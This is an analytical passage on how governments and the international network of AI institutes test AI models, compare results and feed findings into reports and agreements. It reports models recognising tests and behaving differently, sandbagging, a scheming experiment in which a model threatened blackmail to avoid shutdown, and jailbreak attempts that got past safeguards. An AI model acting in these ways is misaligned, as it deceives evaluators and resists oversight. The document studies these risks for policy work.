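### Missed dangers and false alarms

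An agreement that depends on tests can fail if the tests are flawed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results generalize much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluating groups of AI agents adds many more sources of variation than evaluating one model.

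Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines "evaluation awareness" as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. A model that was also capable of deception could behave well for the evaluators and badly after release. This worries researchers more than an ordinary mistake because repeating the test won't reveal the bad behaviour.

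To agree on how to respond to a clean test result, the two states in the example would need to know how often the test misses real dangers. Suppose both think there is an even chance that a kind of model is dangerous, and a test that never raises false alarms finds nothing wrong. If the test detects 80 per cent of real dangers, the chance of danger falls to about 17 per cent, and restraint is no longer worthwhile. If it detects only 30 per cent because models often recognise that they are being tested, the chance falls only to about 41 per cent, and restraint is still worthwhile.

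The usual reply is to give evaluators more access. Apollo Research wants them to be able to examine a model's internal workings. Another Apollo post, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that researchers have learned much of what they know about sandbagging by reading the reasoning that models write out. It calls on policymakers to help keep that reasoning readable.

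Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that once a model adjusts its behaviour to a test, even full access to its training records and its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) does not solve the problem. Rost is right that disclosure isn't a cure. But states can cooperate using an imperfect test if they understand its failures, and deeper access should help evaluators learn how often the test misleads them.

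Tests can also exaggerate dangers. In July 2025, UK AISI researchers criticised studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its users don't want. They said many of these studies relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to expose a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept removing the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended such demonstrations as a way to educate people about the risks. The demonstrations show that a behaviour is possible, but a government estimating *p* also needs to know how often it would happen.

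David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used the British criticism to attack this kind of testing in general. An evaluation body that admits weaknesses in its field will sometimes help people who want to ignore the subject. It should still admit those weaknesses, because a rival government has little reason to believe an evaluator that never finds fault with its own methods.

### National interests

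A rival also has reason to ask whom an evaluator works for. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to American regulators, distinguishes "issue advocates", who offer evidence that narrows the choice of policies to fit their position, from "honest brokers", who offer evidence that broadens it. Foreign governments will tend to see the American center as an advocate because it has orders to ensure American dominance.

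The same study describes the risk of "information capture", in which firms gain control of their regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. Evaluation bodies face a similar risk because developers provide the models and much of the information about them.

A biased source can still be useful if everyone knows its bias. If the American center reported that a leading American model was dangerous, Chinese officials would have good reason to take the finding seriously, because the center had a strong incentive not to report it. Publishing a test's details or running it jointly also makes the results more credible, but not when only one side can obtain the model. Variengien and Martinet observed that institutes whose mandates focus on national security will find it harder to share what they know.

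### Waiting for proof

Governments can also call for more evidence as a way to avoid acting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent arguments against AI laws with earlier ones from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, whose defenders also said the science was too uncertain. It quotes S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco who later turned against its campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

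They add that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

In "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy," Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should require strong evidence of risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposals too vague and complain that it did not disclose five authors' industry ties. Readers should have known about those ties, but the argument is reasonable, because a badly designed ban could do a lot of harm and be hard to reverse.

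Casper and colleagues offer a good way to settle much of this dispute by distinguishing rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about the process they must follow, such as registering models and reporting accidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence and are much less burdensome.

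They list fifteen measures of this kind, beginning with a national institute to study and evaluate AI. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and Britain only one, its institute. A government that creates an evaluation body but requires no information from developers has therefore accepted that evidence is needed but done little to get it.

The two-state example also shows that states don't need proof of disaster to justify restraint, which was worthwhile once the chance of disaster passed 30 per cent, or 70 per cent if states were tempted to cheat. A state that expects to gain by carrying on has a reason to keep asking for another test. Governments could guard against this by agreeing beforehand how strong the evidence must be and what they will do when it arrives.

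### From access to evidence

In September 2026, after leading AI companies had promised to let in outside evaluators, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* addressed how to make sure their results would be useful. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and still produce nothing that another government could use.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that policymakers ask what someone is claiming, what the evaluators tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions. People often use a model's score on it to support inflated claims about how well the model reasons. UK AISI's Zero Energy result likewise supports a claim about one simulated network much better than a claim about real companies.

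An agreement between states would have to match its wording to its tests, because a promise not to release "dangerous" models leaves every result open to argument. Both sides could check a promise not to release any model that completes a named test with specified tools and a specified number of attempts, provided that their laboratories would get the same result.

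## How the international network makes national tests comparable

Careful laboratories can get different results from the same model. In autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same public reading test, as part of the first joint testing exercise by the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 82.7 in the American run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. Since then, much of the Network's work has gone into finding out what causes such differences.

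### Ten members and no powers

The Network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US was its first chair, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). Neither China nor India is a member.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself a "forum". Members planned to cooperate "in line with our mandates" on research, testing, guidance (including shared ways of interpreting test results) and the inclusion of more countries. They would share results "as appropriate". The Network therefore cannot order a member to run a test, publish a finding or restrict a model, and if a government keeps a result secret, the other members can only ask for it.

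The first agenda covered more than test methods. Governments and charities committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as fake images. Members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative, reproducible and open to many kinds of participant, and they planned to base a shared approach on these qualities.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the group's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). As the network's coordinator, Britain agreed to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance,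 but the announcement gave it no authority over the other members.

### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

In February 2026 the Network published what its members had agreed on in San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points:

1. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design or run it.
2. They should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the test.
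3. They should decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
4. They should check the quality of the design and of the results, even when money is short.
5. They should describe each evaluation separately in their report, including how they elicited the model's capabilities.
6. People who are not specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
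7. Evaluators should estimate the uncertainty in their results and design tests that reflect real conditions.
8. They should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

A good evaluator was probably doing most of this already, but the list now lets a government judge another member's report by standards both have accepted. For example, a report that said only that a model "passed" would fail the second and seventh points.

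The members also published five questions they had not settled. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), three institutes had written papers on some of them by the members' next technical meeting, in Seoul in July 2026.

| Open question | Member's paper by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators use a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to real harm? | None listed |
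| What should they put first when money, time and staff are limited? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, and start with light tests |
| What information should they share? | Canada: as much as they safely can |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None listed |
| How should they test whole AI systems, including the software around the model? | Singapore: build realistic test environments, and grade how a system reached its result as well as the result itself |

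The question about risk models matters most for governments. A chemistry test score means little to a minister unless somebody can explain how the knowledge tested might help a person build a weapon. Some participants in San Diego correctly pointed out that many evaluations do not try to measure risk at all, but that doesn't settle what a safety evaluator should do.

### How an evaluator gets from a purpose to a score

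The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science released its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, at the Seoul meeting. It covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. It is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests that the American center, CAISI, released for comment in January 2026 and described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

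The table follows an evaluation through the steps in the Network's guidance. The differences in the last column are illustrations.

| Step | What the evaluator settles | How two careful bodies could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Why it is running the test | One wants to compare two models, the other to estimate the risk of misuse |
| Quality to be measured | A precise definition, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions | One includes laboratory skills, the other only theory |
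| Choice of test | Which existing questions fit the definition and have the right difficulty | They choose different sets of questions |
| Protocol | How to put the questions and score the answers | One gives credit for a partly correct answer |
| Capability elicitation | Which prompts and settings bring out the ability | One spends a day improving its prompts, the other a month |
| Running | Which version of the model to use, from which provider, and how many times | One tests a compressed copy of the model |
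| Checking | Whether faults, cheating or refusals distorted the score | One finds a fault that the other misses |

The guidance deliberately leaves some of these choices open. Members want evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare models, but allow prompts to vary with the purpose of the test. An evaluator measuring each model's maximum capability may need a different prompt for each one, while another evaluator may prefer identical prompts. Both would be following the guidance, but their scores could differ by several points.

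During elicitation, an evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises may end up with one that works for those questions but few others. The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five for trying things out by hand, 70 to 80 per cent for improving prompts, and the other 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score.

This precaution makes the final score less precise, because an evaluator that starts with 500 questions would have only 100 to 150 left for the published result. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large set can keep a bigger share for that result.

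Other differences are harder to see. A model's answers can vary between runs even when the evaluator sets its "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. Two companies may offer the same downloadable model with different limits on how much text it can handle. The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate any large gap. Evaluators should keep complete records, including the exact model version, provider, prompts and settings, so that another laboratory can find out why its results differ.

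In the final checks, evaluators read what the model did, especially in failed or strange runs. The model may have looked up the answers online or found a solution left in the test environment. If it wrote that it thought it was being tested, evaluators should report that alongside the score.

The guidance excludes a lot:

- tests of AI agents, although many of the same practices apply to them
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
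- tests of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task
- assessments that need specialists to judge the model's work
- "open-world" evaluations, a new field that tries models on long tasks in realistic conditions
- how to build a new test
- how to interpret results.

Most of the British findings that have worried ministers came from kinds of test on this list, including those on jailbreaks, self-replication and novices doing laboratory work. Automated tests are still a sensible place to start, because they are easy to repeat and the network's members expect new evaluators to begin with them. The members plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

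Leaving out interpretation is harder to defend, because two governments could follow every step of the Network's guidance, both find that a model answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and still disagree about whether that is dangerous. The American draft has a third part on analysing and reporting results, while the Network's guidance ends with running and checking a test. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that the guidance does not cover interpretation.

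### When 60 and 48 per cent may be the same result

Governments need to know whether two scores really differ before they ask what a score means. Suppose two bodies each test the same model on 100 independent questions. The model answers 60 per cent correctly in Body A's test and 48 per cent in Body B's.

Each result depends partly on which questions the body happened to pick. For two separate samples of *n* questions, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about

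1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / *n* + 0.48 × 0.52 / *n*).

| Questions per body | Difference found | 95 per cent interval | Chance of a gap this big if there is no real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points | −2 to 26 points | About 9 per cent |
| 400 | 12 points | 5 to 19 points | Less than 0.1 per cent |

With 100 questions each, the margin is about 14 points and the interval includes zero, so one body may just have drawn easier questions than the other. With 400 questions each, the margin falls to about 7 points and chance is a very unlikely explanation. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

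They could also have saved effort by using the same questions. Suppose both used the same 100, and the model got 16 right only in A's test and four right only in B's. The gap is still 12 points, but the margin is now about 8, because the questions no longer differ in difficulty between the two tests. Joint testing makes this easier, because partners can agree on the questions beforehand.

Ruling out chance does not explain why the two results differ. Suppose the test measures safe behaviour instead, and both bodies get exactly the same answers from the model. In 12 of every 100 answers, the model warns the user that the request is illegal and then helps anyway. A's grader accepts those answers because of the warning, but B's rejects them, so A reports 60 per cent safe answers and B reports 48 per cent.

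More questions would not close the gap. With 400 questions, there would be 48 such answers and the gap would still be 12 points. The bodies would only become more certain of a difference that comes entirely from their graders. Different prompts can also create a gap that more questions won't remove. If A asks the model to reason step by step and B asks for an immediate answer, A may measure a higher ability however many questions they use.

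The two bodies can find the cause by swapping one part at a time. If A's grader marks the answers B collected and the gap disappears, the gap came from the graders. If it remains, B can try A's prompts. To do this, they have to share their prompts, their code and the model's full answers, which is more than most governments publish.

### Three joint tests

Since 2024 the Network has published three joint tests, all designed mainly to study methods.

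| Published | Leaders | Models | Languages | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the three tests | Public tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2; only Mistral Large for hacking | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language; about 130,800 hacking attempts |
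| July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), UK (hacking) | Two unnamed agents for fraud and leaks; two unnamed open models for hacking | 9 in the fraud and leaks part | 156 tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |

Both causes in the worked example appeared in the November 2024 test. On school mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first recorded a score of 89.9 per cent for the model, Britain's 94.8 and the United States' 96.4. The three institutes exchanged code and records and found that their software had extracted the model's answers in different ways and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

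The gap on the reading test came from deliberate choices. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the British used basic ones. Both margins of error were under half a point, so chance can't explain a gap of more than nine points. The American score is probably the better guide to what the model can do, and the British score to what it does without much help. Either score could mislead a government that didn't know which of these it measured.

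For the February 2025 language tests, members removed many such differences by having Singapore run all the tests on one platform. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members also agreed on all the hacking prompts beforehand, which saved time when they compared results. Each institute then had people check the answers in the languages it knew. Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

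*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the language part. On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards usually worked slightly less well outside English, although English did worse than several other languages on privacy. Safeguards failed most often against attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of those attempts acceptably.

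More important for evaluators, the automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a disagreement of 15 per cent does not necessarily move the score by 15 points. But the most common error was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which pushes the score upwards.

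In one case, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained how and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted the answer as factual and cautious, but the human reviewer rejected it because the model had helped invade someone's privacy.

Translation created problems that no grader could solve. Canada's institute translated prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but that makes it harder to be sure that tests in two languages are equally difficult. They also note that most languages had few reviewers and that the published results came from a single run.

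### Harder tests with agents

The July 2025 tests covered AI agents, which can use tools and take several steps on their own. Members gave agents tasks such as handling private files or dealing with hidden instructions to transfer someone's money. The tools were simulated, so no real money could move. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 per cent for one agent and 23 per cent for the other.

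These rates are much lower than those from February, but they do not show that agents are that much more dangerous than chatbots, because the models and tasks were different. In some tasks, the evaluators also counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools, so the pass rate measures competence as well as safety. A government that cared only about safety would have to separate the two.

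Grading also became harder. The two automated graders' verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. When an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, they classed the request as harmless. They were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so no single correction would work for every language.

In the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings to see which affected the results. The choice of test made by far the biggest difference. The two models solved roughly 8 to 11 per cent of tasks in one public set, Cybench, and 57 to 68 per cent in another, Intercode. Changes to the prompts had no significant effect overall, although they had mattered a good deal in the 2024 reading test. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a setting with little effect in one test will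 have little effect in another.

Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. In one task, the instructions named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, every attempt failed, and the agents could not download a file that a person could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of one model's failures and 13 per cent of the other's.

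Some agents detected that their test environment was artificial, partly because it contained obviously invented data. When South Korea and Singapore ran their own test of agents, they used more realistic email addresses and copied the behaviour of real tools. They also marked a safety condition as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the point where it could have violated that condition.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports real results of the kind shown in the worked example. Both institutes ran the same 11 scenarios ten times with each of three models and counted the runs in which the agent met every safety condition.

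| Model | Fully safe runs in Singapore | Fully safe runs in South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57 per cent | 35 per cent |
| B | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |
| C | 14 per cent | 3 per cent |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, which is encouraging, but their scores differed widely. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in how they had set up the exercise and in the software connecting each model to its tools. Ten runs of one scenario provide less information than ten independent questions, so the usual margin of error would understate the uncertainty in these figures.

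If governments had agreed that an agent must be fully safe in at least half of its runs, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. A ranking can help a company choose a product, but a rule with a fixed threshold works only if laboratories agree on the score itself.

### Joint testing in 2026

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no published joint test by the Network after July 2025. Papers on the two 2025 exercises appeared in January 2026, but the Network had already reported on those tests in 2025. Most of the work that has continued in public is between pairs of countries. South Korea and Singapore published their results in January, and Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 in July. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed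 AI security partnership* (2026).

Two countries can organise a test more easily than ten, and may trust each other with more sensitive material. The other eight then have to rely on what the pair publishes. Smaller institutes also lose a chance to practise.

That loss matters because members' experience is already uneven. Adan and colleagues examined every member's role in the three joint tests. Singapore and the UK led parts of all three and ran models in each. There is no documented case of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. For the July 2025 tests, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so Kenyan staff were well placed to spot errors in a scoring system they didn't control.

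Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published reports may omit some work, and that Canada or Kenya may have chosen a smaller role. Even so, the reported division of work limits what the joint tests can show about comparability. When Singapore runs a test in ten languages on its own platform, the results are comparable because one laboratory produced nearly all of them. Ten governments would have stronger evidence if several of their laboratories had repeated the test and got the same results. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of the work.

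### From "safety" to "measurement"

The name change probably helped keep the United States in the Network, because American aims there fit a network about measurement better than one about safety. The American center had dropped "safety" from its own name in June 2025, and it did not take part in the joint test published the following month. It then hosted the San Diego meeting at which the Network also dropped the word. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) linked the center's participation to the commerce secretary's instructions and to promoting innovation and American values, and said the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

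This evidence is circumstantial. The United States might have stayed under the old name, and the British government gave other reasons for changing it. But all ten founders were still members in July 2026, when the US government was openly hostile to international regulation of AI. If the United States had left, the Network would have lost the government with the closest ties to most of the leading developers.

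The Network had never set any risk thresholds before it was renamed, and its members' progress towards them has since slowed. In 2024 the members wanted a common approach to assessing risks and interpreting tests. Since the renaming, they have listed the use of risk models as an open question and left interpretation out of their first guidance. That guidance covers automated tests, so it cannot provide the shared thresholds that governments promised at Seoul to develop.

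Concentrating on measurement first was still reasonable, because a threshold is of little use while two competent institutes can get results of 57 and 35 per cent from the same model. But better measurement alone will not produce a threshold. Somebody has to decide how much danger is too much, and the Network's members have no mandate to decide that for their governments.

As a more modest step, every member could follow the advice in the French institute's paper on priorities and work out, before one shared test, which results would change what it does next. Governments would then learn how far apart they are on risk before any of them had to commit to a limit.

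## How national findings enter international reports and agreements

Presidents and prime ministers have to negotiate any shared limit on AI, but few of them read test reports. They rely on scientists to summarise the published research and on advisers to explain what it means.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. They intended its findings to support later summits, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The project became the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and again in February 2026.

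More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The full draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

The International AI Safety Report's advisory panel gives only technical feedback, and Yoshua Bengio's writing team decides what to do with it. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the main summary line by line. Without that step, Bengio's team can probably work faster and write more bluntly. But no government has endorsed the findings, so any government can ignore one without contradicting itself.

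UK AISI, a national evaluator, helps to run the International AI Safety Report, the main international summary of its field. Nine UK AISI staff and five from Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, make up the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The writers had full discretion over the content, so British influence on the findings is probably small, but a government that distrusts Britain might still object to its role.

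The second edition covers less ground than the first. It leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to others, including a new UN panel, and focuses on risks from the most capable models, which are also the risks that UK AISI mostly studies.

### What happens to the caveats

In December 2025 UK AISI reported that models scored almost 90 per cent higher than experts at giving advice on laboratory problems. Two months later, the international summary by Bengio and colleagues cited a different study, in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts at solving problems with virology experiments. The two figures are easy to confuse. UK AISI measured how far the models' score exceeded the experts', while the other study measured the share of experts the model beat, even if only by a narrow margin.

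The international report keeps the main caveats but leaves out some technical details. The summary of its biology chapter puts the 94 per cent figure next to a warning that the effect on real danger is very uncertain. According to the longer text, this is because a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials, and because researchers who want to avoid breaking weapons treaties often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The summary mentions only "a recent model", and neither passage gives a margin of error or describes the tools the model had. An evaluator would have to consult the original study for those details.

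In the same chapter, the tests that led to action were the developers' own. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's danger level. OpenAI took similar precautions with two of its systems. Both companies had decided beforehand what level of ability would require more protection, so even an inconclusive test was enough to trigger it. Governments have written few such rules into law.

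The international report also becomes outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that autonomous cyber-attacks remained limited because AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. By April, Mythos Preview had completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Although this was a simulation, the explanation ministers had read in February already needed revising.

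There is little sign that governments rely on the report when they negotiate. Kanishka Narayan and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, both recommended the 2026 edition to policymakers in forewords, but neither foreword commits a government to anything. Vaishnaw singled out thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to act if a model reaches a certain level.

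The first edition came out a few weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, so it had an obvious chance to influence an agreement. At the summit, 60 countries signed a 799-word statement that was mostly about economic opportunities. Olson reports in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, complained that the summit should at least have addressed the report's security concerns. The United States refused to sign even this statement. Britain also refused, but its stated reason was that the text was not clear enough about global governance.

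### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year. The panel covers the opportunities and effects of AI as well as the risks, so its scope is much wider than the International AI Safety Report's.

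The panel has 40 members from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The members include two people from the United States and others from Russia, Iran and Israel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*.

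The American government opposed the panel. Its representative, Lovelace, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. She also called the selection of members "nontransparent". The panel only writes reports and has no authority over governments, but a government that expects those reports to lead to rules has a reason to object early.

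The panel's first output was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July. The panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It counted more than 40 sets of rules and ethical guidelines worldwide, which were inconsistent and largely untested, and noted that developers still ran many safety assessments themselves, according to The Next Web (2026). It called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards, which comes close to prescribing policy, something the panel may not do.

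The United Nations (2026) announced its report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. Bengio co-chaired it, according to Mila, and his other report had already appeared twice with help from more than 30 countries and organisations, so the UN's claim to be first depends heavily on the word "global". The overlap should help the two projects avoid duplicating work, but it also makes them less independent, so a government that sees the same conclusion in both should not count it as two separate opinions.

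The UN panel probably can't obtain a test result that a government or company wants to keep secret. Its task is to synthesise "existing research", which gives it no obvious right to demand anything more. The General Assembly could not easily have granted such a right, because its resolutions generally don't bind states. Someone would have to volunteer the result, and the panel could hardly cite it in a public report without disclosing at least part of it. So if the US government stops CAISI from publishing its assessments, the panel loses access to them too.

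Delegates discussed the preliminary report at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that July. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, and a second meeting will take place in New York that May.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September, while the scientists were preparing their next report, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). This is a cautious step towards an agency like the one Belfield imagined. The countries left open who would set the thresholds or measure whether a model had crossed one.

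None of the three initiatives that followed in November seems to have gone as far on thresholds.

| | Paris Call | Secretary-General's call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 November | 23 November | Proposed on 30 November |
| Backers | Six states, ten companies, four civil society groups | António Guterres | The British government |
| Role of testing | A common framework and a public collection of results | A shared testing regime as a possible first step | Independent checks on developers, with standards that UK AISI will propose |
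| Capability threshold | None | None | None so far |
| Deadline | None | About November 2027 | G20 summit of 27–28 November 2027 |
| Status | Signed but not binding | A request to states | A proposal without an agreed text |

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security places the greatest demands on evaluation bodies. French President Emmanuel Macron convened the meeting that produced it. According to a Canadian government statement reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), the countries that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also listed Japan, which is not in the Canadian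 statement.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and said they would use the Network's work. They want evaluators to focus especially on hacking, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. All but the sensitive results would appear in standard formats in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

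The repository would be very useful if it were built, because a government could look up a model and compare what several evaluators had found. But the Network's members had listed the design of report templates as an open question only months earlier, and each signatory can presumably decide that an awkward result is sensitive. Only two of the six countries that signed, Canada and France, are members of the Network. Britain coordinates the Network and took part in the Paris meeting, but did not sign. The states that promised the repository therefore don't control most of the test results that would make it useful.

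Developers who signed also agreed to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have a way to shut the models down. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. These promises cover some of the gaps in outside testing, since a whistleblower can tell a government about a problem that the developer kept from its evaluators.

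The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's content but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. The US treasury secretary had attended the meeting, however.

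Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

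A deadline makes delay easier to see, but Guterres can't enforce one. His term ends in December 2026, and he said he would recommend the subject to his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* described an agreement as difficult to reach because the United States and China are competing for supremacy in AI.

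Burnham wants leaders to agree on his proposed Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in Manchester, four days after Guterres's year runs out. Of his four guardrails, the one on independent experts matters most to evaluation bodies. 10 Downing Street says experts should be able to check that "developers are managing those risks". This is broader than testing a finished model, since it could include a company's security, training and response to accidents.

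UK AISI's task is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami later in December 2026. These may be the first detailed part of the compact. Few people know what form the rest will take, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of reporting by Politico. Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami, and was expected to start private talks rather than make any big announcement there.

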